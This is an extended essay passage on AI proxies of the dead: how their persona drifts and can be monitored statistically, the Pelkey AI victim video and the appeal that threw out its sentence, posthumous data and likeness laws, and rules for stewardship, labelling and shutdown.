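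A model's answers about itself can stay the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models fill in a questionnaire about their own symptoms at three points in an 18-turn conversation. For the most pronounced character, the average score rose by 0.2 on a 36-point scale, while observers' ratings of the conversation fell by 3.5. A proxy could therefore keep giving Ana's opinions correctly in a test while sounding less and less like her in ordinary conversation.

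Models may drift differently in emotional conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models over up to 15 turns and found only slight drift during coding and writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models moved much further from their default assistant character. Talking to a deadbot is closer to therapy than to coding, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found drift in the opposite direction, with models returning to their default. We cannot tell from these two results which way a deadbot would drift in a long conversation with a mourner.

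Reminders worked better in *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, where a single reminder restored the default assistant. But developers have trained that character into the model, whereas a reminder can only point a prompted proxy back to Ana's record. Tuning the proxy on that record may help. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how accurately each turn in simulated civic meetings could be matched to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, this accuracy shifted by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for tuned ones, although tuning helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

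### Stored conversations, corrections and retraining

Starting a new conversation removes this kind of drift unless the proxy stores old conversations. Suppose Ana's son tells the proxy about his new flat, and it replies that she always knew he would manage on his own. The software saves the exchange, and a month later it retrieves that reply along with Ana's own messages. The proxy then builds on the reply as if Ana had said it. Li and Lan found that users told deadbots about their present lives and so formed new memories in which the dead person seemed to take part. If the software also saves users' corrections, it saves the ones that idealise the person along with the accurate ones. Li and Lan's interviews did not measure how far any of the bots had moved from its source.

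Stored conversations can also carry habits from one base model to the next. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that models that inherited another model's saved sessions took on some of its behaviour. One small model scored about 35 points higher when it worked from a larger model's history. Faults could also spread this way, so if a builder changes models to get rid of a bad habit, the saved conversations may bring it back.

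Retraining on saved conversations is riskier, because the proxy learns from its own guesses. Suppose Ana called people "love" in 10% of her 3,000 messages, and her proxy uses the word in 30% of the 6,000 replies it writes in its first year. If the builder tunes the next version on all 9,000, the word appears in 2,100 of them, or 23%, and two thirds of the model's examples of Ana's style are imitations. The same thing happens to opinions. In a 2024 article in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. In Ana's proxy, that material includes much of what distinguishes her from other retired nurses.

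The builder can prevent most of this drift by labelling every generated sentence and keeping it out of the record and the tuning data. Corrections from relatives belong in a separate file, under each relative's name.

### When the questions or the source change

A proxy's accuracy can fall even if its software doesn't change. In the original test, Ana's proxy was right on 77% of the questions where the record contained something useful and on 59% of the rest. As the years pass, her family will ask more about jobs, partners and pay offers that she never heard of. If the record covers only a fifth of their questions, the expected accuracy drops from 69% to about 63% (0.2 × 77% + 0.8 × 59%). Repeating the original 200 questions would not reveal this drop, because the proxy would still match 138 of Ana's answers. The builder has to take a sample of the family's real questions and count how many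 the record covers.

A living person's views may change while the proxy stays the same. Suppose a man repeats 80% of his answers after two weeks but only 70% after two years. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains the 20% he didn't repeat after two weeks, so the further ten points are a rough estimate of how much his views have changed. Patients' treatment preferences can also change, so a model that predicts them needs recent answers.

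A community's views can change quickly after a model is built. If a flood destroys the only bridge, many of the 400 people who opposed the new road may decide they need it, but a model built before the flood will still output 600 in favour and 400 against. Births and deaths would also change the figures over time. No software check can detect either change, so the ministry would have to survey a new random sample.

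### A monitoring procedure for Ana's proxy

On the day of release, the builder chooses a fixed set of questions: Ana's 200 test questions with her answers, 50 questions that the record answers, and 50 on topics the record does not cover. The builder saves the proxy's answers and the exact model, instructions, record and settings that produced them. They ask all the questions again whenever any of those four inputs changes, and also every three months, because suppliers do not always announce changes to a model. Each question starts a new conversation, with stored conversations switched off.

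They also run the unchanged proxy several times at the start to measure how much its answers vary by chance, because random variation can easily look like a change of opinion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that common remedies for stereotyped survey simulations made each simulated person answer more randomly. In a simulated survey repeated after ten days, opinions appeared to change about twice as much as among real people.

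Suppose the supplier replaces the base model and the proxy now matches 124 of Ana's answers instead of 138. The builder compares the two versions question by question:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version right | 114 | 24 |
| Launch version wrong | 10 | 52 |

The 166 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. On the other 34, the new version lost 24 correct answers and gained 10. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 34 questions would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split by squaring the difference between losses and gains and dividing by their total:

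(24 − 10)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 14² ÷ 34 = 5.8

The *p*-value is about 0.02, so two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifty. The proxy has probably become less accurate. If the builder had treated 138 and 124 as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, the *p*-value would have been about 0.14, and they might have dismissed the drop as chance.

A short test is much less useful. Suppose the new version loses five correct answers and gains two on a 40-question test. The fall is 7.5 percentage points, about the same as before, but if gains and losses were equally likely, seven changed answers would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Even a 200-question test would miss the decline about one time in three if the true rates of loss and gain were those in the table.

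Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If the builder treats any *p*-value below 0.05 as drift, 20 separate reruns of a stable proxy have about a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The builder should confirm a suspicious result with further runs and some new questions before concluding that the proxy has drifted. They should also read the answers that the proxy used to get right and now gets wrong, since an error about Ana's change of mind on strikes matters more than one about her favourite biscuit. Before release, the family can mark a dozen answers that no new version may get wrong.

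Accuracy can stay the same while the proxy invents more answers, so the builder should count refusals separately. At launch, Ana's proxy answered 18 of the 50 questions that her record doesn't cover. Suppose the new version answers 13 that the old one declined and declines 2 that the old one answered, so that it now invents answers to 29 of the 50. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 13 to 2 less than one time in a hundred. The builder should also watch for new refusals among the 50 questions the record does answer.

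Untraceable claims also need a separate count, so every three months the builder traces a new sample of 100 claims from real conversations. A claim that the proxy drew from a stored conversation counts as untraceable, even if the software shows that conversation as the source.

Once the figures show a change, the builder can look for the cause by altering one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
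|---|---|
| New base model | The old and new models, with the same record and instructions |
| Long conversation | The same questions at the start and after thirty exchanges |
| Stored conversations and corrections | The proxy with stored conversations switched on and off |
| Retraining | The latest tuned model and one tuned only on Ana's own words |
| New kinds of question | The share of the family's questions that the record covers, now and at launch |
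| Changed source | A living source's new answers and their old ones |

The builder can make the first comparison only while the old model still runs, so they should do it before the supplier's retirement date. For the second, they can copy a long conversation and ask the test questions in the copy, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did, so that the questions don't affect the real conversation. When the answers are free text, the builder can use the method in *SPASM* (2026), which is to ask the same questions at set points, turn each answer into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the first answer. A large distance shows that the answer has changed, but the builder has to check the answer against Ana's own words to tell whether it has become less accurate.

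### What a fixed question set misses

The procedure cannot detect when the proxy makes something up about a subject that nobody thought to include. Suppose the proxy passes every test in June. In July the granddaughter asks about a weight-loss drug that came out after Ana's death, and the proxy gives a firm opinion in Ana's voice. The 50 questions with no answer in the record give an estimate of how often the proxy does this, but they can't catch this opinion. The quarterly sample of claims might, if it includes the conversation.

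Repeated use also makes a question set less informative, because the builder may adjust each new version of the model until it recovers the lost answers. Someone other than the builder should therefore keep part of the set secret and report only the totals. Once the builder has used a question for adjustment, it no longer works as a test, and Ana cannot supply a replacement.

### Frozen at death or allowed to develop

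If Ana's proxy was frozen at death, any change in it is a fault, as assumed so far. But Morris and Brubaker also describe proxies that evolve, and a change in one of those is not necessarily a fault.

The case for freezing the proxy is that Ana tested and approved one version and can never approve another. The evidence about its accuracy also concerns that version. Freezing gives the builder a fixed target and lets the family read the proxy's answers as they would old letters, allowing for their age. Anything added to the proxy later comes from the supplier's training data, the news or the family's corrections, because Ana did not live through later events and form a view of them.

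Ana changed her mind about strikes after she retired, so a proxy frozen for twenty years may make her seem more rigid than she was. A grandson who is six when she dies will become a teenager, and she would not have talked to him then as she did when he was small. She may also have asked for a proxy that keeps up with the family. And suppliers retire models, so a proxy on rented software can't stay frozen indefinitely. A builder can reduce this problem by keeping a copy of a downloadable model, or by accepting a replacement only if it passes the tests.

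The main difficulty with a developing proxy is that nobody can tell development from drift. Suppose Ana opposed assisted dying in her final interview, and eight years later her proxy supports it. The proxy may have followed her reasoning to the conclusion she would have reached, or the latest base model may simply lean that way, and the answer would look the same in both cases. The trial version that the builder made from her pre-pandemic messages offers some evidence, because Ana was alive to say whether it predicted her later views. But even if it predicted her change of mind about strikes, the family can infer little from that about assisted dying.

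Freezing therefore seems the better default for someone who has died. A frozen proxy can still use later facts to explain why an old opinion may no longer apply. For example, Ana advised keeping the house, but her son has since bought a flat. If Ana also asked for a version that keeps developing, the family can run it separately under another name and keep its answers out of her record. There is much less reason to freeze a proxy of a living person or community, because the builder can ask them what has changed.

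## Rules for use, complaint and shutdown

A proxy that passes every test can still do harm if people rely on its words in the wrong setting. In May 2025, an Arizona judge watched an AI-generated likeness of a dead man address the man who killed him, and praised it before passing sentence. An appeals court later had to decide whether that was fair.

### The Pelkey video

On 13 November 2021, Christopher Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at the same red light in Chandler, Arizona. According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. The first guilty verdicts were overturned because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

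Before an Arizona judge sentences an offender, the victim's family can describe the person who died and what the crime has done to them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years keeping a list of things to say and had gathered 48 statements from other people. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales then got stuck on her own statement. She did not forgive Horcasitas, but she could hear her brother in her head saying, "I forgive him," so she wrote a script for her brother too.

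Her husband and a business partner had a few days to make the video. They used several AI tools, a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage of Pelkey. They trimmed his beard, removed the sunglasses from his hat and added a laugh. The video was simpler than Ana's proxy because no language model chose the words. The judge also knew that it showed Pelkey as his family saw him.

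The likeness first said that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), Lang called the forgiveness genuine and said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence.

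After the speech about forgiveness, Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. If the video influenced Lang, it may have done so by making Pelkey likeable. That was close to Wales's goal, which she told NBC News was to humanise him (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026).

Horcasitas's lawyer gave notice of an appeal within hours. Because the defence had not objected at the hearing, the appeals court would step in only for a fundamental error. On 30 September 2026 three judges upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. They compared the video with photographs in an earlier case of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they recorded something that happened, whereas the video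 showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

In October 2026 Wales spoke at a Harvard panel, which O'Grady reported on. She said she had wanted the maximum sentence but had kept her anger out of the script, along with anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She had not made him forgive Horcasitas, she said, because she did not know whether he would have. This is hard to reconcile with what she told Kim in 2025. The script only narrowly fits her later account, because it mentions a belief in forgiveness but never says "I forgive you." Judge Lang still heard "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas," missing the distinction if Wales intended it.

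### When a proxy's words may carry weight

Allowing such videos is defensible. Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing* reprints a post in which the law professor Paul Cassell argues that victim statements exist partly to give the judge a glimpse of the life that was lost. He thinks an AI likeness builds on what families already do with older technology. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, told Kim that she saw no major legal or ethical problem, since no jury saw the video and nobody had submitted it as evidence.

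The prosecutors and the family defended the video on appeal. Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports their argument that it clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos at such hearings. The prosecutors added that it agreed with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. Relatives have long told judges what the dead would have wanted, so it is fair to ask why Wales may say "Chris would have forgiven you" but may not have his image say it.

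The appeals court answered that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. A judge can allow for Wales's love and anger when she speaks for herself, but her brother's face makes it easy to forget that the claim is hers. The Irish Times' *The victim delivered a searing impact statement. Just one thing felt off* (2025) points out that the video kept its emotional force even though nobody in the courtroom was deceived. It also asks whether AI ghosts might demand vengeance next. A court that admits forgiving videos would struggle to explain why it excludes vengeful ones, because nobody can check whether either kind reflects what the victim thought.

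Wales has since told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." Her readiness to do this seems to me the best argument against the video, because her reading would give the judge all the same information about what she believes. Real footage could show how her brother looked and moved. The AI version adds only the false impression that Pelkey is speaking.

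The ruling concerns sentencing hearings in one state, and the family can still watch the video at home. But the same reasoning applies to any decision that affects someone other than the listener. In those cases a living person should present the source's recorded words, with their date, and take responsibility for any interpretation. Pelkey's own written statement met that standard. When Ana's daughter argues with her brother about the house, she should send him the passage from the interview without the proxy's reply.

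Ana could give her proxy more authority over her own affairs. For example, she could write that the proxy should decide who gets her jewellery if her children cannot agree. She could also tell them to toss a coin, because the jewellery is hers to give away by any method she likes. But she cannot make the proxy's guesses fair evidence against a stranger, however clearly she authorises them.

### Who can object in law

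Horcasitas could appeal because the video affected his own sentence. Whether anyone can object on behalf of the dead person depends on the country, and often on whether the AI model speaking for them is shown with a face.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the personal data of living people. Recital 27 excludes the dead but lets member states make their own rules for their data. Ana's rights over her messages under the GDPR therefore end when she dies. Her friend can still ask the company to erase the message about the miscarriage, because it is data about a living woman.

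Several EU member states protect personal data after death. Since 2016, French law has let people leave directions for what happens to their data when they die. Italy lets people forbid others, in writing, from exercising many of their data rights over online services after their death, and Spain also respects such a prohibition. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after a death. These laws govern the data that goes into a model, so they matter as much for a text-only proxy as for a video. They are less useful against a sentence the model has invented, and the relatives who could object are often the ones who ordered the proxy.

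American states mostly protect the commercial value of a person's identity. California's protection lasts 70 years after death, and New York's lasts 40 for people who lived there when they died. Both cover only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, which would include a film star but probably not a retired nurse. Since January 2025, California has also required consent for realistic digital replicas of such people in films and sound recordings. Tennessee protects everyone, for ten years after death and longer if the heirs keep using the rights. Its ELVIS Act of 2024 extended this protection to voices, including simulated ones.

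The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness. In that version, the right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it could extend it to as many as 70. Neither the bill nor these state laws protect a way of writing. A company could sell a text bot with Ana's jokes and punctuation, and would risk a claim mainly if it used her name to sell it. Libel law would not help, because in England and most of the United States nobody can sue for libelling the dead. Ana's children would therefore have little remedy for the invented confession about the wrong dose.

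Chinese law gives families more protection. The Civil Code protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation and privacy, and text alone can damage a reputation. Rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, require labels on many kinds of generated content and consent from people whose faces or voices a user edits. Further measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), they cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction while simulating human personality, thinking and communication. A text-only deadbot seems to fit that description.

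Another Chinese draft, on "digital virtual humans", would require separate consent before a company uses sensitive personal information for modelling, and deletion when someone withdraws consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026. The right to withdraw consent is little help to people who have died unless someone else can use it for them.

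| Law | Who can object after Ana's death | Does it cover text in her style? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Living people in the record, about their own data | It covers their data, whatever the model produces |
| France | Heirs, subject to her directions | It covers her data, but not her style as such |
| Italy and Spain | Relatives and certain others, unless she forbade it | As in France |
| California and New York | Whoever holds the rights of a commercially valuable person | No |
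| Tennessee | Her heirs or whoever holds her rights | No |
| NO FAKES bill | Her heirs or whoever holds the right | No |
| Chinese Civil Code | Her spouse, children and parents, or other close relatives if none survive | Possibly, if the text harms her name or reputation |
| China's 2026 interaction measures | Regulators, who supervise the companies | Probably, if the service offers sustained emotional interaction |

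Even a strong right helps only if somebody finds the imitation. Spitale and Germani describe how fans made an avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang without asking his parents, who said that it "exposed scars". In the United States, Indicator's *Digital desecrations* found more than 20 AI videos across four platforms impersonating Renée Good, whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis. Some mocked her death. A family that controls an official proxy cannot control videos like these, and has to ask each platform to remove them.

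### Conditions for an acceptable proxy

Because the law leaves so much open, a family depends heavily on the builder's contract and design. Spitale and Germani list seven features of an ethically acceptable digital ghost:

- the person intended it before death
- the person and the listener both consented
- the builder uses limited data and is open about it
- listeners know that it is a simulation
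- its purposes and its audience are restricted
- the family or estate looks after it
- it has as little freedom to act as possible

The last condition would rule out a proxy that sends messages unprompted or spends money. Ana's proxy could meet all seven conditions, but her husband's would fail because he never expressed any intention. None of the conditions concerns accuracy, so a proxy could meet them all and still give Ana's old opinion on strikes. A builder should therefore add the tests she took while alive.

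Spitale and Germani also want targeted regulation and professional guidelines. They cite Lindemann's proposal to treat griefbots as experimental therapeutic devices, which would require makers to show that the bots are safe and effective before people use them widely. That requirement would suit products sold as help with grief, but it would be a heavy burden for a daughter who pastes her mother's letters into an ordinary chatbot, and nobody could enforce it against her.

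### Labels and quotations

A label prevents people from mistaking a proxy for the person. It would have protected the elderly relatives who didn't know that the person they saw on a video call had died. An earlier draft of China's interaction measures went further and barred services from simulating elderly users' relatives, according to Rahmat Lim &amp; Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

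A notice that software produced a voice doesn't show listeners which of the opinions are real. The Pelkey video's opening words disclosed that it was made with AI, and the judge still treated its forgiveness as Pelkey's. The video also called itself "a true representation" of him, and the appeals court wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

The proxy therefore needs to separate quotation from invention within each answer. Ana's proxy could put her own words in quotation marks, with a date and a link to the recording, and give everything else in the third person as the software's guess. The program should copy the quotations directly from the record instead of having the language model write them, because a model can misquote. The notice also has to be part of the text, so that it stays in when the daughter copies the answer into an email, unless she deliberately deletes it.

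This design prevents the most common confusion but weakens the illusion somewhat, and some families will dislike it. They could keep a warmer voice for stories that Ana told on tape, where the words are hers, and use the plain format for opinions and advice.

### Uses to rule out

Some uses should be off limits even if the proxy is accurate. Advertising is the clearest example, because it lets a company profit from a listener's trust in someone else. Spitale and Germani describe a related danger, in which a company makes a ghost of somebody's grandfather without being asked, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. A ban on advertising should also cover the proxy's own subscription. If Ana's proxy asks her son to renew, he may feel that declining would mean refusing his mother.

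The proxy should not vote or tell people how Ana would vote, whether in an election, a residents' association or a family company. Unlike the people who vote, Ana will not live with the result and cannot change her mind next time.

A ban on new endorsements protects Ana's reputation from causes and products she never chose. It would still allow quoting an endorsement she made while alive, if the quotation is dated and she agreed to public use. The same rule would have kept Joaquin Oliver's avatar out of Jim Acosta's interview unless Oliver had left permission. His parents would have lost a striking way to draw attention to gun violence, but they could have appeared themselves and read their son's writing aloud.

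The builder can instruct the proxy to refuse these requests, but people find ways around instructions. A contract that bars the uses and lets the family claim damages gives the company a reason to prevent those uses. Keeping the proxy on a private site also makes it harder for a campaign or an advertiser to connect it to anything else.

Access should be by invitation and limited to adults. Spitale and Germani worry that young children who can still call a dead parent's avatar may insist that the parent is alive. They also mention that people abused by the person a proxy represents could encounter it without warning. Invitations protect these people better than an age limit does. Neither rule works perfectly at home, since a service can check who opened an account but not who is holding the phone. Ana's six-year-old grandson can listen to her recordings with his mother instead of using the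 proxy.

### Who watches the proxy

Someone has to enforce all these rules. Ana can name a steward, much as she names an executor, and give that person the power to suspend the proxy immediately. The steward should also be able to have a false claim blocked or corrected, but should not be able to write new opinions for Ana.

The steward will often have interests of her own. Ana's daughter, for example, wants to sell the house and may also use the proxy most. Ana could choose a friend from the ward instead, or require two people to agree before anyone widens the proxy's uses. Either of the two should be able to suspend the proxy alone, because a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse. Ana should also name replacements, since a steward can die or lose interest. For the Indigenous elder's proxy, the community's own licence could specify who acts as steward.

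A steward cannot supervise conversations she knows nothing about. The Stanford team that simulated 1,052 Americans faced a similar problem and kept an audit log for each simulation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, participants can see what their simulations are doing and can withdraw consent. Joon Sung Park, who led the research, said that people should own their simulations, as they should their genomic data, and that anyone who withdraws should be able to remove their simulation wherever it is running. Researchers must apply for access to the simulations.

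A participant who reads the log can recognise a use he never wanted or an answer he would never have given. After his death, the steward who inherits the log can recognise an unwanted use if the participant left clear rules, but often can't recognise a wrong answer. The log is therefore more useful if the source has written down what to look for. Ana might ask her steward to check for any answer about her son's drinking, any reply sent outside the family, and any opinion given without a quotation.

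Inheriting the log also creates a privacy problem that the Stanford participants did not have, since their logs record how researchers used a simulation. Ana's log would record what her son confided to her likeness, and his sister should not be able to read that just because she is the steward. The ordinary log could list the date, the subject, the kind of answer and the passages the software used. If someone complained, an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could open the full conversation. Listeners should know this before they start.

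Some of the people a proxy harms will have no connection to the company or the steward. Suppose the invented confession about the wrong dose names the doctor who supposedly covered it up. He is not a customer, and Ana's daughter may prefer to protect her mother's proxy. The company earns money from the subscription and holds all the records, so it is a poor judge of his complaint. He needs somebody independent who can get the proxy's answer and its sources, and order a correction.

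An ombudsman funded by the whole industry could hear complaints about these proxies, and in Europe a data protection authority could already consider a false claim about a living doctor. While the complaint is pending, the company should stop the proxy from discussing the subject and keep the relevant logs. If the doctor wins, the company should send the correction to everyone who received the false answer, because fixing the software does not change what they believe.

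### Switching it off

Ana allowed her proxy to run for five years and named her daughter as the person who could renew it. If her daughter does nothing, the proxy should stop when the five years end. A proxy that renews automatically could run for decades because nobody remembered to cancel a payment. The company should send her daughter a reminder, in its own name, some months before the proxy is due to stop.

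Some listeners will experience the proxy's shutdown as another loss, so they need notice. The company could reduce the hours gradually or let each person choose a last conversation, though no study has tested which is easier to bear. It should also give the family the recordings well before the shutdown date, so nobody renews the proxy just to keep hearing Ana's voice.

Suppose Ana's daughter wants to shut down the proxy after five years, but her brother talks to it every week. Ana gave the decision to her daughter, so the proxy should stop, although her daughter might reasonably agree to a short extension. The answer is less clear if Ana named nobody. Letting any child demand immediate deletion would allow one to take the proxy from the other permanently, but requiring everyone to agree would let one person keep it running forever.

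A fixed term avoids the worst problems of both approaches. During the term, any close relative can have public or shared use of the proxy suspended, but those who want to talk to it privately can continue unless it is harming someone. When the term ends, all the adult children must agree to renew it. If they don't, the company can keep a locked copy for a few months in case the family discovers that someone acted by mistake, then delete it.

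A company may close long before the term ends. StoryFile, a California company that makes interactive video interviews, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. It said it was setting up a way for families to get their materials if it closed. A company should arrange this before the first interview, because a failing company may lack the staff and money to return thousands of recordings. Creditors may also want to sell the recordings and models. Ana's contract should forbid any transfer without her steward's consent and set aside money for deletion, though a bankruptcy court may not enforce every term.

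Deletion itself involves several different things, and the family will want to keep some of them.

| What the company holds | What should happen at shutdown |
|---|---|
| Ana's interviews and messages | Return to the family, then delete the company's copies |
| Summaries and the search index | Delete |
| The tuned model and the copy of her voice | Delete, including backups and copies with suppliers |
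| Conversations with the proxy | Offer each listener their own, then delete |
| The audit log | Keep under lock until the time for complaints has passed, then delete |

Removing one story from a tuned model is difficult, but deleting the whole model is fairly easy if the builder planned for it. Many builders leave the base model unchanged and store the tuning in a small separate file, which they can delete. If a company instead trained one shared model on Ana and hundreds of other clients, it would have to train a new one without her data. The company may resist the expense, but regulators have imposed similar requirements. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

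The company should give the steward a written list of what it deleted, where and when. She can check that the links no longer work and that the suppliers have confirmed their own deletions, but not whether an employee kept the file or Ana's son saved enough of the conversations to build another proxy. A proxy built from those conversations would be based on things the old one made up as well as on Ana's own words.
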